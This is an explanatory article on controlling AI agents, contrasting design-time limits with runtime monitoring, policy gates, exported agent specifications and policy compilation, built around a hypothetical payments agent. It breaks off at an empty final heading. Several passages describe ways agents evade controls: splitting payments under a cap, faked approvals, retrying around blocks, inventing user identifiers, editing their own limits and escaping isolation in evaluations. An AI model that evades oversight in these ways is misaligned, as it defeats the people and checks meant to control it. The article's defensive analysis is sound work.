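# Design-Time Controls and Runtime Oversight of AI Agents

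## What is fixed before an AI agent runs, and what happens after

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools in a loop. The model receives text, proposes an action such as opening a file or paying a bill, receives the result, and proposes the next action. Before the agent starts, the people who build it choose the model, write its instructions, pick its tools and permissions, and test the combination. The limits they set at this stage are called design-time controls. In runtime oversight, people or other software watch, check and interrupt the agent while it acts.

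Agents are often prepared in one place and run in another. A company may configure and test an agent on its developers' machines, then run it on a customer's servers, where the developers, their tests and their notes are not available. Some of the limits set beforehand will still work there and some will not, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside.

### The model and the software around it

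A language model alone takes in text and produces text. According to Hugging Face's developer glossary, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), it has no memory between calls and no loop, and it can request the use of a tool but needs other software to carry out the request. That software, called the harness, also supplies the model's instructions, memory, tools, permissions and limits.

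*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) sets four conditions for the term. A harness must run a loop of reasoning, action and observation, give the model tools that reach an outside environment, and manage the context, meaning the text the model receives on each call. It must also include at least one control that works whether or not the model obeys, so a program that only instructs the model to behave well does not qualify. These controls vary widely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses for coding agents. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines, and its only safety controls are a cost limit and a step limit. OpenAI's Codex CLI has policy rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and a sandbox for three operating systems.

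Before an agent runs, its designers normally choose:

- the model version;
- the system prompt, the standing instructions that come ahead of the conversation;
- the list of tools;
- the permissions, which sort actions into automatic, needing approval, and forbidden;
- the sandbox, a technical boundary around the files, networks and processes the agent can reach;
- the written policies of the organisation that the agent should follow.

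They also hold test results for the whole combination. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) treats permissions and sandboxes separately because each can fail while the other holds. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy files it had no authority to touch, and a strict approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped it.

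Design time is the period before an AI agent runs. The authoring environment is the set of tools, tests, notes and people present during that period. Runtime is the period when the agent acts, though engineers also use the word for the software that executes the agent.

### A payments agent and its three rules

Suppose a company builds an agent to pay its invoices under three rules: the agent pays only known suppliers, asks a person for approval before paying more than $500, and never changes its own settings. Each rule is a control property, a statement the agent's designers rely on about what it will or will not do. The designers can put each rule in several places, and where they put it determines who can change it later.

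| Place | What the rule looks like there | Who can change it there |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | A learned tendency, with no text to inspect | The model's developer, by retraining; anyone who switches the agent to another model |
| System prompt | A sentence in the standing instructions | The agent's designers; developers of the host's software, which may add text around it |
| User instruction | A sentence in the conversation | Any user who can write to the agent |
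| Memory | A line in a stored file that the harness loads into context | People with access to the file, and often the agent itself |
| Policy gate | Code outside the model that allows or blocks an action before it takes effect | The host's administrators |

Training is the hardest stage to change. Fixing a mistake in the training data means retraining the model, as Hugging Face points out, while fixing a mistake in a prompt means changing some text and redeploying. A company that rents its model from a provider gets only general habits from training, perhaps a tendency to ask before spending money, and not specifics such as this year's supplier list.

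According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, people write standing instructions in files named CLAUDE.md, and the agent keeps its own notes based on users' corrections and preferences. The harness loads both at the start of each conversation, and Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration". The model tries to follow them, but strict compliance is not guaranteed, and if two instructions conflict it may pick either. To prevent an action that must never happen, Anthropic tells users to write a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call and that can block the call whatever the model has decided. A hook of this kind is a policy gate. Organisations can also deploy permission rules to every developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, user and project settings cannot override these rules, except in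 a few cases where a stricter lower-level value still applies.

The three rules do not suit a gate equally well. The $500 limit compares one number with another, so a few lines of code can enforce it, provided that somebody is there to approve. The supplier rule needs a list as well, and the gate is only as good as the list. It may also need judgement: a familiar supplier that writes in with a new bank account may or may not count as known. (How well software can check written rules of this sort is a matter for experiment.)

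The simplest way to enforce the rule about settings is to give the agent no means of breaking it. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose planning component cannot write files because the harness never gives it a tool for writing. Similarly, a payments agent with no tool for editing settings cannot change them, unless it also has a general command line. In that case, the sandbox has to protect the settings file. The rule is important because an agent that can edit its settings can raise the approval limit to $5,000.

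Designers can put controls in more than one place. OpenDev has five layers of safety controls, from prompt text to user-written hooks, and Bui intends each to work if another fails. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight harnesses one quarter apart in 2026 and found some movement towards firmer controls, with developers moving behavioural rules from prompt prose into configuration.

### Moving the agent to a new host

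Exporting an agent means moving its configuration out of the authoring environment to run elsewhere. Oracle's Open Agent Specification, or Agent Spec, is a format for doing this. Amini, Benajiba and colleagues (2025) present it in *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* as a way to define an agent once and run it under several frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents.

Software first serialises the agent, turning it into a text file. The short example file in Oracle's *How to Execute Agent Spec Across Frameworks* contains a name, a two-sentence system prompt with a blank for the agent's field of expertise, the name of a Llama model with a placeholder for its address, and one search tool with a description of its inputs and outputs. It does not contain the code that performs the search, because Amini and colleagues kept executable code out of the format for security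 reasons.

An adapter then converts each component in the file into its equivalent in the new framework and returns an object that developers can run, according to Oracle's *Agent Spec Adapters*. In Oracle's example, the adapter builds a model connection from the name and address, passes the system prompt along as an instruction, and looks up each tool by name in a registry, a table of working functions that the new host has to supply. The host supplies the missing values and starts the conversation. It also provides the data behind the tools and any passwords or access keys, which Oracle's *Security Considerations* forbids putting in the file.

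Much of the payments agent's behavior depends on what the host supplies. Suppose the original payment tool contained code that refused any payee missing from the supplier list. The exported file would carry only the tool's name, description and inputs, so the new host would provide its own function under that name. The agent would run whether or not that function made the same check. Its spending limit would also depend on the bank key the host supplied, which might have a $500 ceiling or none.

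The $500 rule transfers somewhat better. Oracle's *Changelog* lists a flag, new in version 26.1.0, that requires a person's approval before a tool runs. The flag applies to the whole tool, so the designers would have to require approval for every payment or split the tool into one for small payments and one for large ones. They could instead write the limit as a branch in a flow, which is a fixed sequence of steps. But AutoGen and CrewAI, two of the four frameworks that Amini and colleagues tested, could not run flows of this kind.

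Amini and colleagues describe adapters as acting as a "compiler" for Agent Spec. The comparison is fair for an agent's structure, but less so for its prompt. A compiler is supposed to preserve what a program does, whereas an adapter can keep every word of a prompt and still change its effect, because each framework adds its own instructions around it. Amini and colleagues ran one agent file under all four frameworks on τ²-Bench, a simulation of retail customer service, with GPT-4.1 as the model. The agent succeeded on 73.5% of tasks under AutoGen and 62.5% under CrewAI. Its rate of succeeding four times out of four was 52.6% under AutoGen and 38.6% under CrewAI. They attribute the differences to how the frameworks wrap the system prompt and request tool use, yet conclude that the tests confirm consistent behaviour, which seems generous. The benchmark measures task success rather than broken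 rules, but an instruction to ask before paying more than $500 would go through the same wrapping.

Some formats include much less. AG2's *AgentSpec*, an unrelated export format in another framework, keeps the agent's name, prompt, tool names and answer format. It deliberately drops middleware (code that runs around the agent's steps and can check them), callbacks, and any prompt text that the harness generates as it runs. Developers have to supply these again when they rebuild the agent. The software raises an error if a tool is missing at that point, but not if the hook for human approval is missing, because the default is to have no hook. ADL, a draft format hosted on the site of the IETF (2026), an internet standards body, does define categories of permission such as network and file access, but the host's software still executes the definition.

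### What stays behind

Even a complete export leaves out most of what the designers knew. For example, the file might not show whether the $500 limit applies to each payment or to a day's total for one supplier, or that the monthly rent has standing approval. It might also omit that the testers used only invoices in dollars, with an approver who always answered within a minute. Somebody in the authoring environment could have answered questions about any of this, but nobody at the new host can. An administrator who does not know why a rule exists will have trouble deciding whether it covers a new situation.

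Agent Spec can store some of this knowledge in a metadata field. According to Oracle's *Agent Spec specification (version 26.1.2)*, the field can carry notes through export and import, but it is optional and empty by default. In Oracle's example file, the metadata and the agent's description are both blank. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of the harness that would preserve part of the rest.

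Notes can also travel with the configuration without reaching the model. To save space, Claude Code removes comments meant for human maintainers from its instruction files before loading them into context. A maintainer at the new host can still read the comments, and so can the model if it opens the file directly, but in an ordinary session the model gets the rule without the reason for it. Anthropic says that the notes the agent writes for itself do not pass to other machines or to cloud environments. If the payments agent had learned over six months which suppliers send duplicate invoices, a copy on another machine would start without that knowledge.

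### Three ways a control can fail

A control may not be carried over to the environment where the agent runs. Examples are the approval hook that AG2's export omits and the supplier check inside the old payment tool. Controls can be missing in tests as well as in deployment. Gertler and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, which ran without the safeguards of its released products. According to that account, the models bypassed isolation controls and compromised outside systems.

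A control may also disappear or go out of date after it arrives. In a long session, the harness saves space through compaction, which replaces older context with a shorter version, usually a summary. Claude Code then rereads the main project instruction file from disk. It does not do this for instructions that a user gave only in conversation, and Anthropic advises users to move those into the file if they want them to last. A manager's rule of "nothing above $500 without me" is therefore weaker in the chat than in the file. A supplier list can go out of date without any change to the agent. If the company drops a supplier and nobody updates the list at the new host, the gate continues to let payments to that supplier through.

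A model may also fail to follow a control that is in place and current. Bui reports "instruction fade-out", in which the opening instructions lose influence as a session grows longer. OpenDev's harness responds by inserting reminders just before the model makes a decision. A policy gate does not rely on the model's compliance for the actions it covers, but somebody still has to install the gate and keep it up to date.

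The distinction affects both testing and repair. Rewording a prompt will not fix a missing hook. Testing whether the model obeys a rule in a fresh session, with the full prompt in context, will not show that compaction removes the rule three hours later. An investigator who finds a $900 payment made without approval has to establish what was in the model's context before concluding that it disobeyed.

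### Whether the two phases are separable

All of this assumes a line between what designers assemble and what later runs. Bui distinguishes the two sharply. "Scaffolding" is the work done before the first prompt, which includes compiling the system prompt, building the tool descriptions and registering any subagents. The "harness" handles everything afterwards, including tool calls, compaction and the enforcement of safety rules. Gertler and colleagues reply that in practice the harness reassembles or extends the scaffold's contents at runtime, so the scaffold is "continuously recomputed". They use "harness" to cover both.

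They cite Bui's paper in support, and its details support their claim. OpenDev assembles its prompt and tool list before the first message, but rebuilds both whenever the set of tools changes. Selecting a different model mid-session rebuilds the whole agent, and connecting an external tool server gives the agent new tools on its next turn. A tester who approved OpenDev at start-up would have approved only the first of several configurations it can have in one session.

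Other sources also use "scaffolding" and "harness" inconsistently. Barbaste and colleagues call the two words near-synonyms in practice. The United Nations University's policy framework, *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), describes the harness as a "surrounding scaffold". Hugging Face distinguishes them by function, defining scaffolding as the material the model works from and the harness as the layer that runs the model. It also acknowledges that many such terms have no agreed definition.

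Some designs fall in between. In *From Prompt to Harness* (2026), the small coding agent's harness sets the list of tools before the first model call of each request and keeps it fixed until the request ends.

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) separates the changes a running application can make itself from those that need outside authorisation. The application can add agents, replace tools or reroute work within an "envelope" of permitted behaviour, which a separate specification declares. The envelope covers which tools each agent may use, where human approval is mandatory, how much the application may spend, and which changes it may make to itself. A deterministic checker compares each proposed change with the specification before it takes effect. Changing the envelope requires authorisation from outside the component that coordinates the agents. The prototype enforces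 a subset of this design. In the reported runs, a script approved every request, so the results show that the checkpoints intercept actions, but not whether a human reviewer would catch a bad one.

Gertler and colleagues are right that prompts and tool lists change after the designers set them, and "harness" is the better word for them collectively. But the separation that Luo and Leon-Garcia describe does not require them to stay fixed. The payments agent could keep gaining tools and losing old context, as long as neither the agent nor any software it controls could alter the supplier list, the $500 limit or the settings file.

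## What theory says can carry over from design time to runtime

The idea that a program should have no means of altering its own limits long predates language models. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share, and it asked a panel of specialists how to make them safe. Anderson (1972) reported the panel's conclusions in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The panel worried most about a malicious user who already had legitimate access and could write programs to take over the machine from inside. An AI agent also has legitimate access to a company's systems and can often write and run code there, so the comparison applies even if the agent isn't malicious.

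### The reference monitor

The panel proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. A policy gate in front of a payment tool is a small example. Anderson sets three requirements:

- The monitor must always run. If the payments agent can also reach the bank through a command line, a gate on the payment tool does not control payments.
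- The monitor must be tamper-proof. If the agent can edit the file that holds the $500 limit, the limit has no force.
- The monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Ordinary testing does not satisfy the last requirement. Anderson notes that if a team of hired attackers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown. A language model that reviews approval requests, like the one in OpenAI's Codex CLI, is too complex to check exhaustively, unlike a comparison between a payment and $500. The model therefore cannot be a reference monitor in Anderson's sense, though it may still catch many bad requests.

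Anderson also describes a commercial system that failed all three requirements. Honeywell's hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this restriction for most of the work it did on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor instead, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Attackers had also broken into it several times in authorised exercises.

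### The case for and against separation

If the monitor must be tamper-proof, a running agent must not have access to its authoring tools, because those tools can change the agent's rules. A payments agent that can reach them can change its own limits, and even a gate that works perfectly will then enforce the new ones. The argument requires only that agents could edit their own configuration. How often they do so is an empirical question.

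The same reasoning applies to the tools that produce the gate. Anderson says developers must either certify their compilers free of hidden entry points or check the output independently. If a company automatically translates its written payment policy into code, an agent that can edit the policy document or the translator can change the gate without editing its code directly. Anderson also warns against developing programs on a machine that does live work, since the systems of the time could not keep out a malicious user.

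A reasonable argument against sealing an agent is that a sealed agent is hard to correct. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a purchasing agent whose policy blocks every supplier outside the catalogue, including one that the company legitimately needs in an emergency. If the only people who can fix the rule work in an authoring environment that the host cannot reach, the purchase has to wait for them. The host also lacks the designers' reasons for the rules, so nobody there can settle a doubtful case such as the monthly rent.

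The usual reply is that updates can come through a separate, authorised channel. For example, an administrator could sign a new supplier list, and the gate would accept only lists with a valid signature. The agent could request a change but not make one. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) formalises this arrangement. In its model of access control, the monitor checks the granting or removal of a right as it checks any other action, and only a user with control over an object can grant others access to it. Rules can therefore change during operation even though the monitored program cannot change them.

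Explanations are easier to provide, because reading a rule does not require permission to edit it. The designers could send the host a read-only copy of the rules and the reasons for them. Anderson's requirement justifies withholding the power to change rules, but not withholding the explanations. There may be other grounds for withholding some material, since an agent that can read its own test cases might treat them differently from real work.

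The authorised channel has drawbacks, because somebody must be available to use it and it becomes a target itself. An agent that cannot edit the supplier list may still persuade an administrator to add a fraudulent supplier. On balance, the case for removing every design-time resource is weak, but the case for separating the power to change rules seems strong, at least for rules whose violation would cause serious harm.

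Separation also doesn't prevent false inputs, so a gate whose rules nobody can alter may still act on text that an outsider wrote. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, among policies that refer to earlier events in a run, the more precise ones depend on content that an attacker can write into the record. If the payments gate looks for approval in the agent's conversation, a supplier can fake it by typing "approved" on an invoice. The gate should get the approval directly from the system where managers give it.

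### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider studies monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program before it takes a forbidden one. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider's main result is a proof that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every violation happens at a definite point in a single run and nothing that follows can repair it.

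"No payment above $500 without prior approval" is a safety property. The agent breaks the rule when it sends an unapproved payment of $501, and the monitor can stop the agent just before it does.

A monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce the rule "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice." However long an invoice has waited, the agent could still pay it tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Stopping the agent would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, in which a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but cannot make the seller deliver.

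Adding a deadline to a requirement does not always make it enforceable at runtime. "The agent pays every valid invoice within 30 days" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only stop the agent cannot enforce it, because an unpaid invoice would still be unpaid when the 30 days ran out. Schneider makes this point about a guarantee of access to a resource within a fixed number of seconds. If the limit counted the program's steps instead, a monitor could enforce it by halting the program.

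*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the analysis to agents whose tool calls carry data and often cannot be reversed. One of its examples is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, which a gate can enforce by keeping a running daily total for each recipient, provided it has a trusted clock. The payments agent may need a similar control because it could split a $900 invoice into two $450 payments, and a gate that checked each payment alone would allow both.

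Experiments suggest that this kind of failure is realistic. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on a task in which individually permissible disclosures could together exceed the user's consent. The agent exceeded that consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, but one that tracked their combined effect eliminated the failures.

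No gate of this kind can enforce another of Ray's rules, that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The gate cannot recall a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment first would penalise an agent that was about to confirm. A system that held each payment until the confirmation arrived could enforce the rule, but the designers would have to build that delay into the payment process beforehand.

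These results assume that the gate has reliable facts. Amounts and dates are usually reliable, but a judgment about whether a supplier counts as known may not be. With a fallible judge, reducing missed violations means accepting more false alarms. Designers can set the judge's threshold on test examples to limit the rate of misses. Ray shows that this limit holds in deployment only if the violations there resemble those in the test set, and that a strict enough limit may make the gate block everything.

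These monitors cannot enforce some rules because no single run breaks them. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but must not let the reason for a busy slot affect what it offers. Suppose the assistant proposes Tuesday when the user's Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential interview, although the same slots are free in both cases. Neither message looks wrong on its own, so the leak can be detected only by comparing the two runs.

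Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every leak of this kind, whatever model it uses. They also asked nine language models to judge each action in a constructed example separately. The models approved nearly all of the actions, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six guardrails they surveyed compares runs. Comparing runs would only partly solve the problem for real agents, because their behavior varies at random and a difference between two runs may be due to chance.

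For the payments agent, a comparable rule might be that the order of payments must not depend on which suppliers the company secretly plans to drop. The best control is probably to design the agent so that it never receives the list of planned cuts, because it then cannot act on the list. This protection still works after the agent is exported, as long as the new host does not supply the list.

### Guarantees that depend on assumptions

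Design-time proofs are also limited because they apply to a mathematical model of a system, and the real system may differ from it. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) gives the general form of what they prove as A → [α*]S. This means that if assumptions A hold at the start, safety condition S holds after any number of repetitions of the modelled process α.

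Moving a system to a new host can undermine the guarantee if the starting assumptions are false there or the host behaves in a way that the model does not include. In either case, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the running system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) states that a proof covers the real system only to the extent that the model is adequate. The runtime therefore has to check both the assumptions and whether the model matches the host's behavior.

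Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, work out how to do this for computer-controlled physical systems. Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller measures the water level, chooses a flow, and runs again within a fixed time. It may choose any inflow that could not overfill the tank before it runs again.

Suppose the tank holds 100 litres and contains 98, and the controller is assumed to run at least once every 4 seconds. The largest inflow it may set is (100 − 98) / 4 = 0.5 litres per second. After 4 seconds the tank is exactly full, and the controller can close the valve. But if the controller is late and takes 6 seconds, 3 litres flow in and the tank overflows. This happens because the timing assumption was false, even though the controller set a permitted flow and the proof is correct.

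ModelPlex derives its runtime checks from the model and proves them correct. A model monitor checks whether the model can explain the change between consecutive readings, so it can detect a late controller or a stuck valve. A controller monitor checks the chosen flow before it takes effect. A prediction monitor checks whether a limited departure from the model could make the next state unsafe. If a check fails, the system switches to a fallback action that the designers have already proved safe. A monitor that only detected overflows would be easier to build but would react too late.

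The method needs a bound on how far the real system can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer state that without one, nobody can guarantee safety.

Part of this approach suits language-model agents well. Mitsch and Platzer check the choices of the controller that runs the tank rather than verifying the controller itself, so a language model could replace the controller. The payments gate works the same way. A proof about the gate covers the written policy, not the model. The proofs in *Tether* (2026), a policy engine for agents, have the same scope.

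The other monitors are much harder to reproduce. A simple equation relates the water level to the flow, but no comparable equation describes how an agent's context affects its next action or how a supplier will respond to an email. No one has a bound on how far the action or the response can depart from expectations. A sensor can measure the water level, but many of the relevant facts here are hard to measure, such as whether a manager understood the payment she approved.

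The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current runtime monitors for agents give guarantees for only one step or a short sequence. Model checking, which explores the states a system can reach, can handle richer rules about the order of events, but realistic tasks have too many states to explore. Safe fallbacks are also less obvious. Refusing a payment is usually safe, but stopping halfway through a batch could leave the accounts inconsistent.

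Designers can still list their assumptions and have the host check as many as possible. For the payments agent, they might assume that the payment tool matches the tested version, the supplier list is less than a day old, invoices are in dollars and an approver is available. Software can check all of these before each payment, but it cannot easily check whether the supplier list is correct or whether the designers missed an assumption.

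### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how much the assumptions can matter. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs when the design-time assumptions hold and in 40% of runs when they fail, and that they fail in 5% of runs. The overall rate of violations is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.095%, or about 2.1%

This rate is about 21 times what designers would find if they tested the agent only where the assumptions held. A runtime monitor that stops 90% of violations, whether or not the assumptions hold, would reduce the violation rate to about 0.21%.

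The last step assumes independence, meaning that the monitor is equally likely to stop an impending violation whether or not the design-time assumptions hold. This will often be false. If the supplier list is out of date, a monitor that consults the same list will make the same mistake as the agent. The weakness would be serious, because more than 95% of the violations in this example occur in runs where the design-time assumptions have failed.

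| Situation | Violations per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Assumptions always hold, no monitor | 10 |
| Assumptions fail in 5% of runs, no monitor | about 210 |
| Same, with a monitor that stops 90% of violations in both cases | about 21 |
| Same, but the monitor stops only 50% when assumptions fail | about 101 |
| No violation monitor, but a check stops 80% of runs where assumptions fail | about 50 |

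The last row suggests that checking assumptions directly can be worthwhile even if the check is imperfect. However, the check would stop 4% of all runs, and 60% of those would have finished without a violation.

The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't try again after a violation is blocked. Ray shows that a gate's scores on recorded examples may not predict its performance once blocking changes what the agent does next. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes agents that found other unsafe routes after a block, or invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check. If the payments agent tries once more after a block, and the monitor again has a 90% chance of stopping it, 19% of violations get through and the overall rate is about 0.40%. Real catch rates have to be measured by testing monitors.

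### Whether one layer of enforcement can be enough

In a May 2026 position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues argue that no single layer of enforcement is enough to keep an agent safe. They divide safety among three layers. A user layer checks the agent's plan against the user's intentions and the organisation's policies. An operational layer checks that the agent has authority to act under current conditions. A functional layer controls the action as it happens. The guarantee from each layer supplies the assumption for the next.

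Bensalem and colleagues base their argument on when information becomes available. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. Software can check the plan against the rules before the robot moves, but it cannot yet determine whether one of the rooms will be closed for a medical procedure, because the same plan could be made on a day when the room is open and on a day when it is closed. Similarly, it cannot determine from the fact that a corridor is open whether a resident will step into the robot's path. They conclude that any design with fewer than three separately certified stages must either leave something unchecked or implicitly contain the three stages.

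The premise about information is sound. Someone who approves the payments agent's plan on Monday cannot know whether the supplier's bank details will still be correct on Friday. Any control that relies entirely on design-time or planning-time information has this limitation.

The claim that three is the minimum number of stages is less convincing. It depends on three requirements that already assign each kind of safety to its own stage. The exception for stages "in disguise" also makes the claim hard to refute. If a single gate checked policy, current conditions and the action itself at different times, Bensalem and colleagues would count it as three layers. They acknowledge that they do not claim single-layer certification is impossible under every definition, which is a weaker position than their title suggests.

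Bensalem and colleagues' only worked example is a robot, which suits their scheme better than a payments agent would, because a robot needs continuous control while it moves and a payment is a single event. The scheme also checks the whole plan before the agent observes anything, but a payments agent must read invoices before it can plan, and it may revise its plan after each one. Bensalem and colleagues justify the early check by noting that actions are often irreversible. A gate before each irreversible action would address that concern without a separate planning stage.

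Their formulas for overall safety also contain an error. They give a "lower bound" of 0.830 for the robot, but the exact value from the same inputs is 0.826. The formula adds back the cases in which each pair of layers fails together but omits the correction for all three failing at once, which makes it an upper bound. A second calculation, which they call exact, gives 0.857 because its inputs imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of cases, while the first uses 2%. They describe the figures as illustrative, and the argument about information does not depend on them. But anyone who used the formula to certify a system could overstate its safety.

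They also note that if developers replace the language model, the structure of the layers carries over but the probabilities have to be estimated again from new runs. And if several layers use the same language model, one fault may affect them all. In their scheme each layer checks something different and all must succeed, so for given individual failure rates, overlapping failures reduce the total number of unsafe runs. Overlap is harmful for a monitor that acts as a backup to the agent, because the monitor then fails when the agent does.

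### Which requirements belong at runtime

Koch and Wellbrock offer a more practical way to decide where each control should go. Their ODTA test, published in April 2026, asks four questions about a requirement:

- Observability: can software see the relevant event before or as it happens?
- Decidability: is the rule clear enough for software to apply?
- Timeliness: can the software intervene early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
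- Attestability: if enforcement is imperfect, can somebody later reconstruct what happened from records?

A requirement that meets the first three criteria is a candidate for runtime enforcement. One that fails any of them but is attestable should mainly be checked in a later audit. Requirements that depend on contested values or context need human judgement. If software can neither observe nor reconstruct the event, the control has to be built into the design.

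Koch and Wellbrock apply the test to a purchasing agent. A list of approved suppliers and a threshold for human approval belong at runtime, because software can compare an order with a list or a number before sending it. Restricting the agent to purchasing systems belongs partly at design time, since it depends on which credentials the agent receives. Fairness in ranking suppliers needs human judgement and periodic audits. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a vague requirement often doesn't belong in a runtime rule, and that turning it into a gate may block useful work without making the agent more trustworthy.

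These placements seem sensible, and the test's result for "the agent eventually pays every valid invoice" matches Schneider's. Software has no event to observe when the agent simply continues not to pay. The test is less reliable for the rule that payment order must not depend on planned supplier cuts. The rule looks suitable for runtime because payments are visible, the rule is short and precise, and a gate could act in time, but the proof by Pandey and colleagues rules out a gate that sees one run at a time and raises no false alarms. A careful user might give the rule a lower mark for observability, but the test does not cover whether one run contains enough information to reveal a violation.

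The evidence for the test is also limited. Koch and Wellbrock derived it from 24 existing sources and a worked example, without new experiments. Each answer is yes or no, with no fixed threshold for deciding between them. Koch and Wellbrock recommend studying whether different people would classify requirements the same way.

The answers can also change when the agent moves to another host. The $500 approval rule satisfies timeliness where a manager responds within a minute. Where approval takes two days, the rule may cause the company to miss payment deadlines, and the people there will have a reason to switch it off.

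## Tests of written rules compiled into enforceable checks

Under the approval rule, the agent must get a manager's approval before paying more than $500. Software cannot enforce this English sentence until someone translates it into a test on particular tools and data, called a compiled policy. Several research groups now use language models to do the translation, and their experiments measure how much rule-breaking the compiled checks prevent and how often the translation is wrong.

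### From a sentence to a gate

The work has six steps:

1. Extract the clause from the policy document, keeping its wording so that anyone can later trace a blocked payment to the sentence behind it.
2. Bind the clause to tools and data fields. "Paying" may cover one tool that sends money now and another that schedules a transfer. "$500" has to refer to a field such as `amount`, and "approval" to a record in some system.
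3. Write the rule in code or formal logic.
4. Check that the rule can work and that it means what the sentence means.
5. Install it in a policy gate.
6. Evaluate each tool call the model proposes.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write rules in Datalog, a logic language that began as a way to query databases. Their system, FORGE, first circulated under the name PCAS. In a simplified version of its notation, the approval rule could look like this:

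```
Deny(a) :- is_tool(a, "send_payment"),
           tool_arg(a, "amount") > 500,
           not HasApproval(a).
```

The gate blocks any call to the payment tool for more than $500 if no approval exists. For example, if the agent proposes a $900 payment without approval, the gate blocks it and returns an error that gives the reason. The agent then asks the manager for approval. Once the record shows her approval, the gate allows the agent's second attempt.

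Someone still has to define `HasApproval`, because the English sentence doesn't specify how. The airline policy in τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, similarly requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiles this clause so that each attempted change uses up one "yes", even if the attempt fails for a technical reason. FORGE's version accepts a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even about a different reservation. Applied to payments, FORGE's version would let a manager's approval of a $600 invoice cover a $9,000 invoice later in the same session.

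### Who translates, and what checks the translation

| System | Translator | Check on the translation | Language model in the enforcement path |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | A language model choosing from conditions that people have coded | Fixed structural tests, then a replay of old transcripts | No |
| FORGE | A person or a language model | Comparison of rules with source text, plus logical analysis | Only if a rule calls one |
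| VeriGuard | A language model, which writes code and a contract for it | Generated tests, then a program verifier | Yes, to fill in the inputs |
| PolicyGuide | A language model, which draws a workflow graph | Automated validation and manual review | Yes, to judge each step |

In NOMOS, the language model, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, only matches each clause to a condition from a fixed list and to the tools that clause should govern. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that win a majority vote. People prepare the list and the code to evaluate each condition beforehand, so the $500 rule would compile only if somebody had already coded a condition for unapproved payments above a limit. Ordinary software then tests whether each rule can function.

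Those tests were needed because 29 of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the retailer had structural defects. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first, and the model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. That included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated a customer and every tool would have stayed blocked. A payments gate would have the same defect if it blocked the tool for requesting approval until approval arrived. In a separate extraction with every check switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

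FORGE allows more freedom in the rules and relies more on review. When a language model does the translating, Palumbo and colleagues check that every requirement in the text has at least one rule (coverage) and that every rule has a basis in the text (faithfulness). They say the translation carries no formal guarantee. Once the rules are in Datalog, FORGE guarantees that no action the policy denies will run, provided that every relevant action passes through the gate and the gate receives accurate facts.

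*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest towards proof. A language model writes the policy as a Python function, along with a contract stating what must be true before and after the function runs. The system asks the user about ambiguities, or picks the most likely reading if no user is available. It then generates tests, and a program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the function meets the contract. The system returns failures to the model for another attempt.

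*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) covers procedures rather than single actions. It compiles a policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault and getting consent. A second language model tracks the agent's position in the graph and prompts it with the next step. The gate is weaker than the others because it doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run. It blocks the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then switches off until the next message, so the call goes through if the agent repeats it despite the warning.

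### Violations and task success

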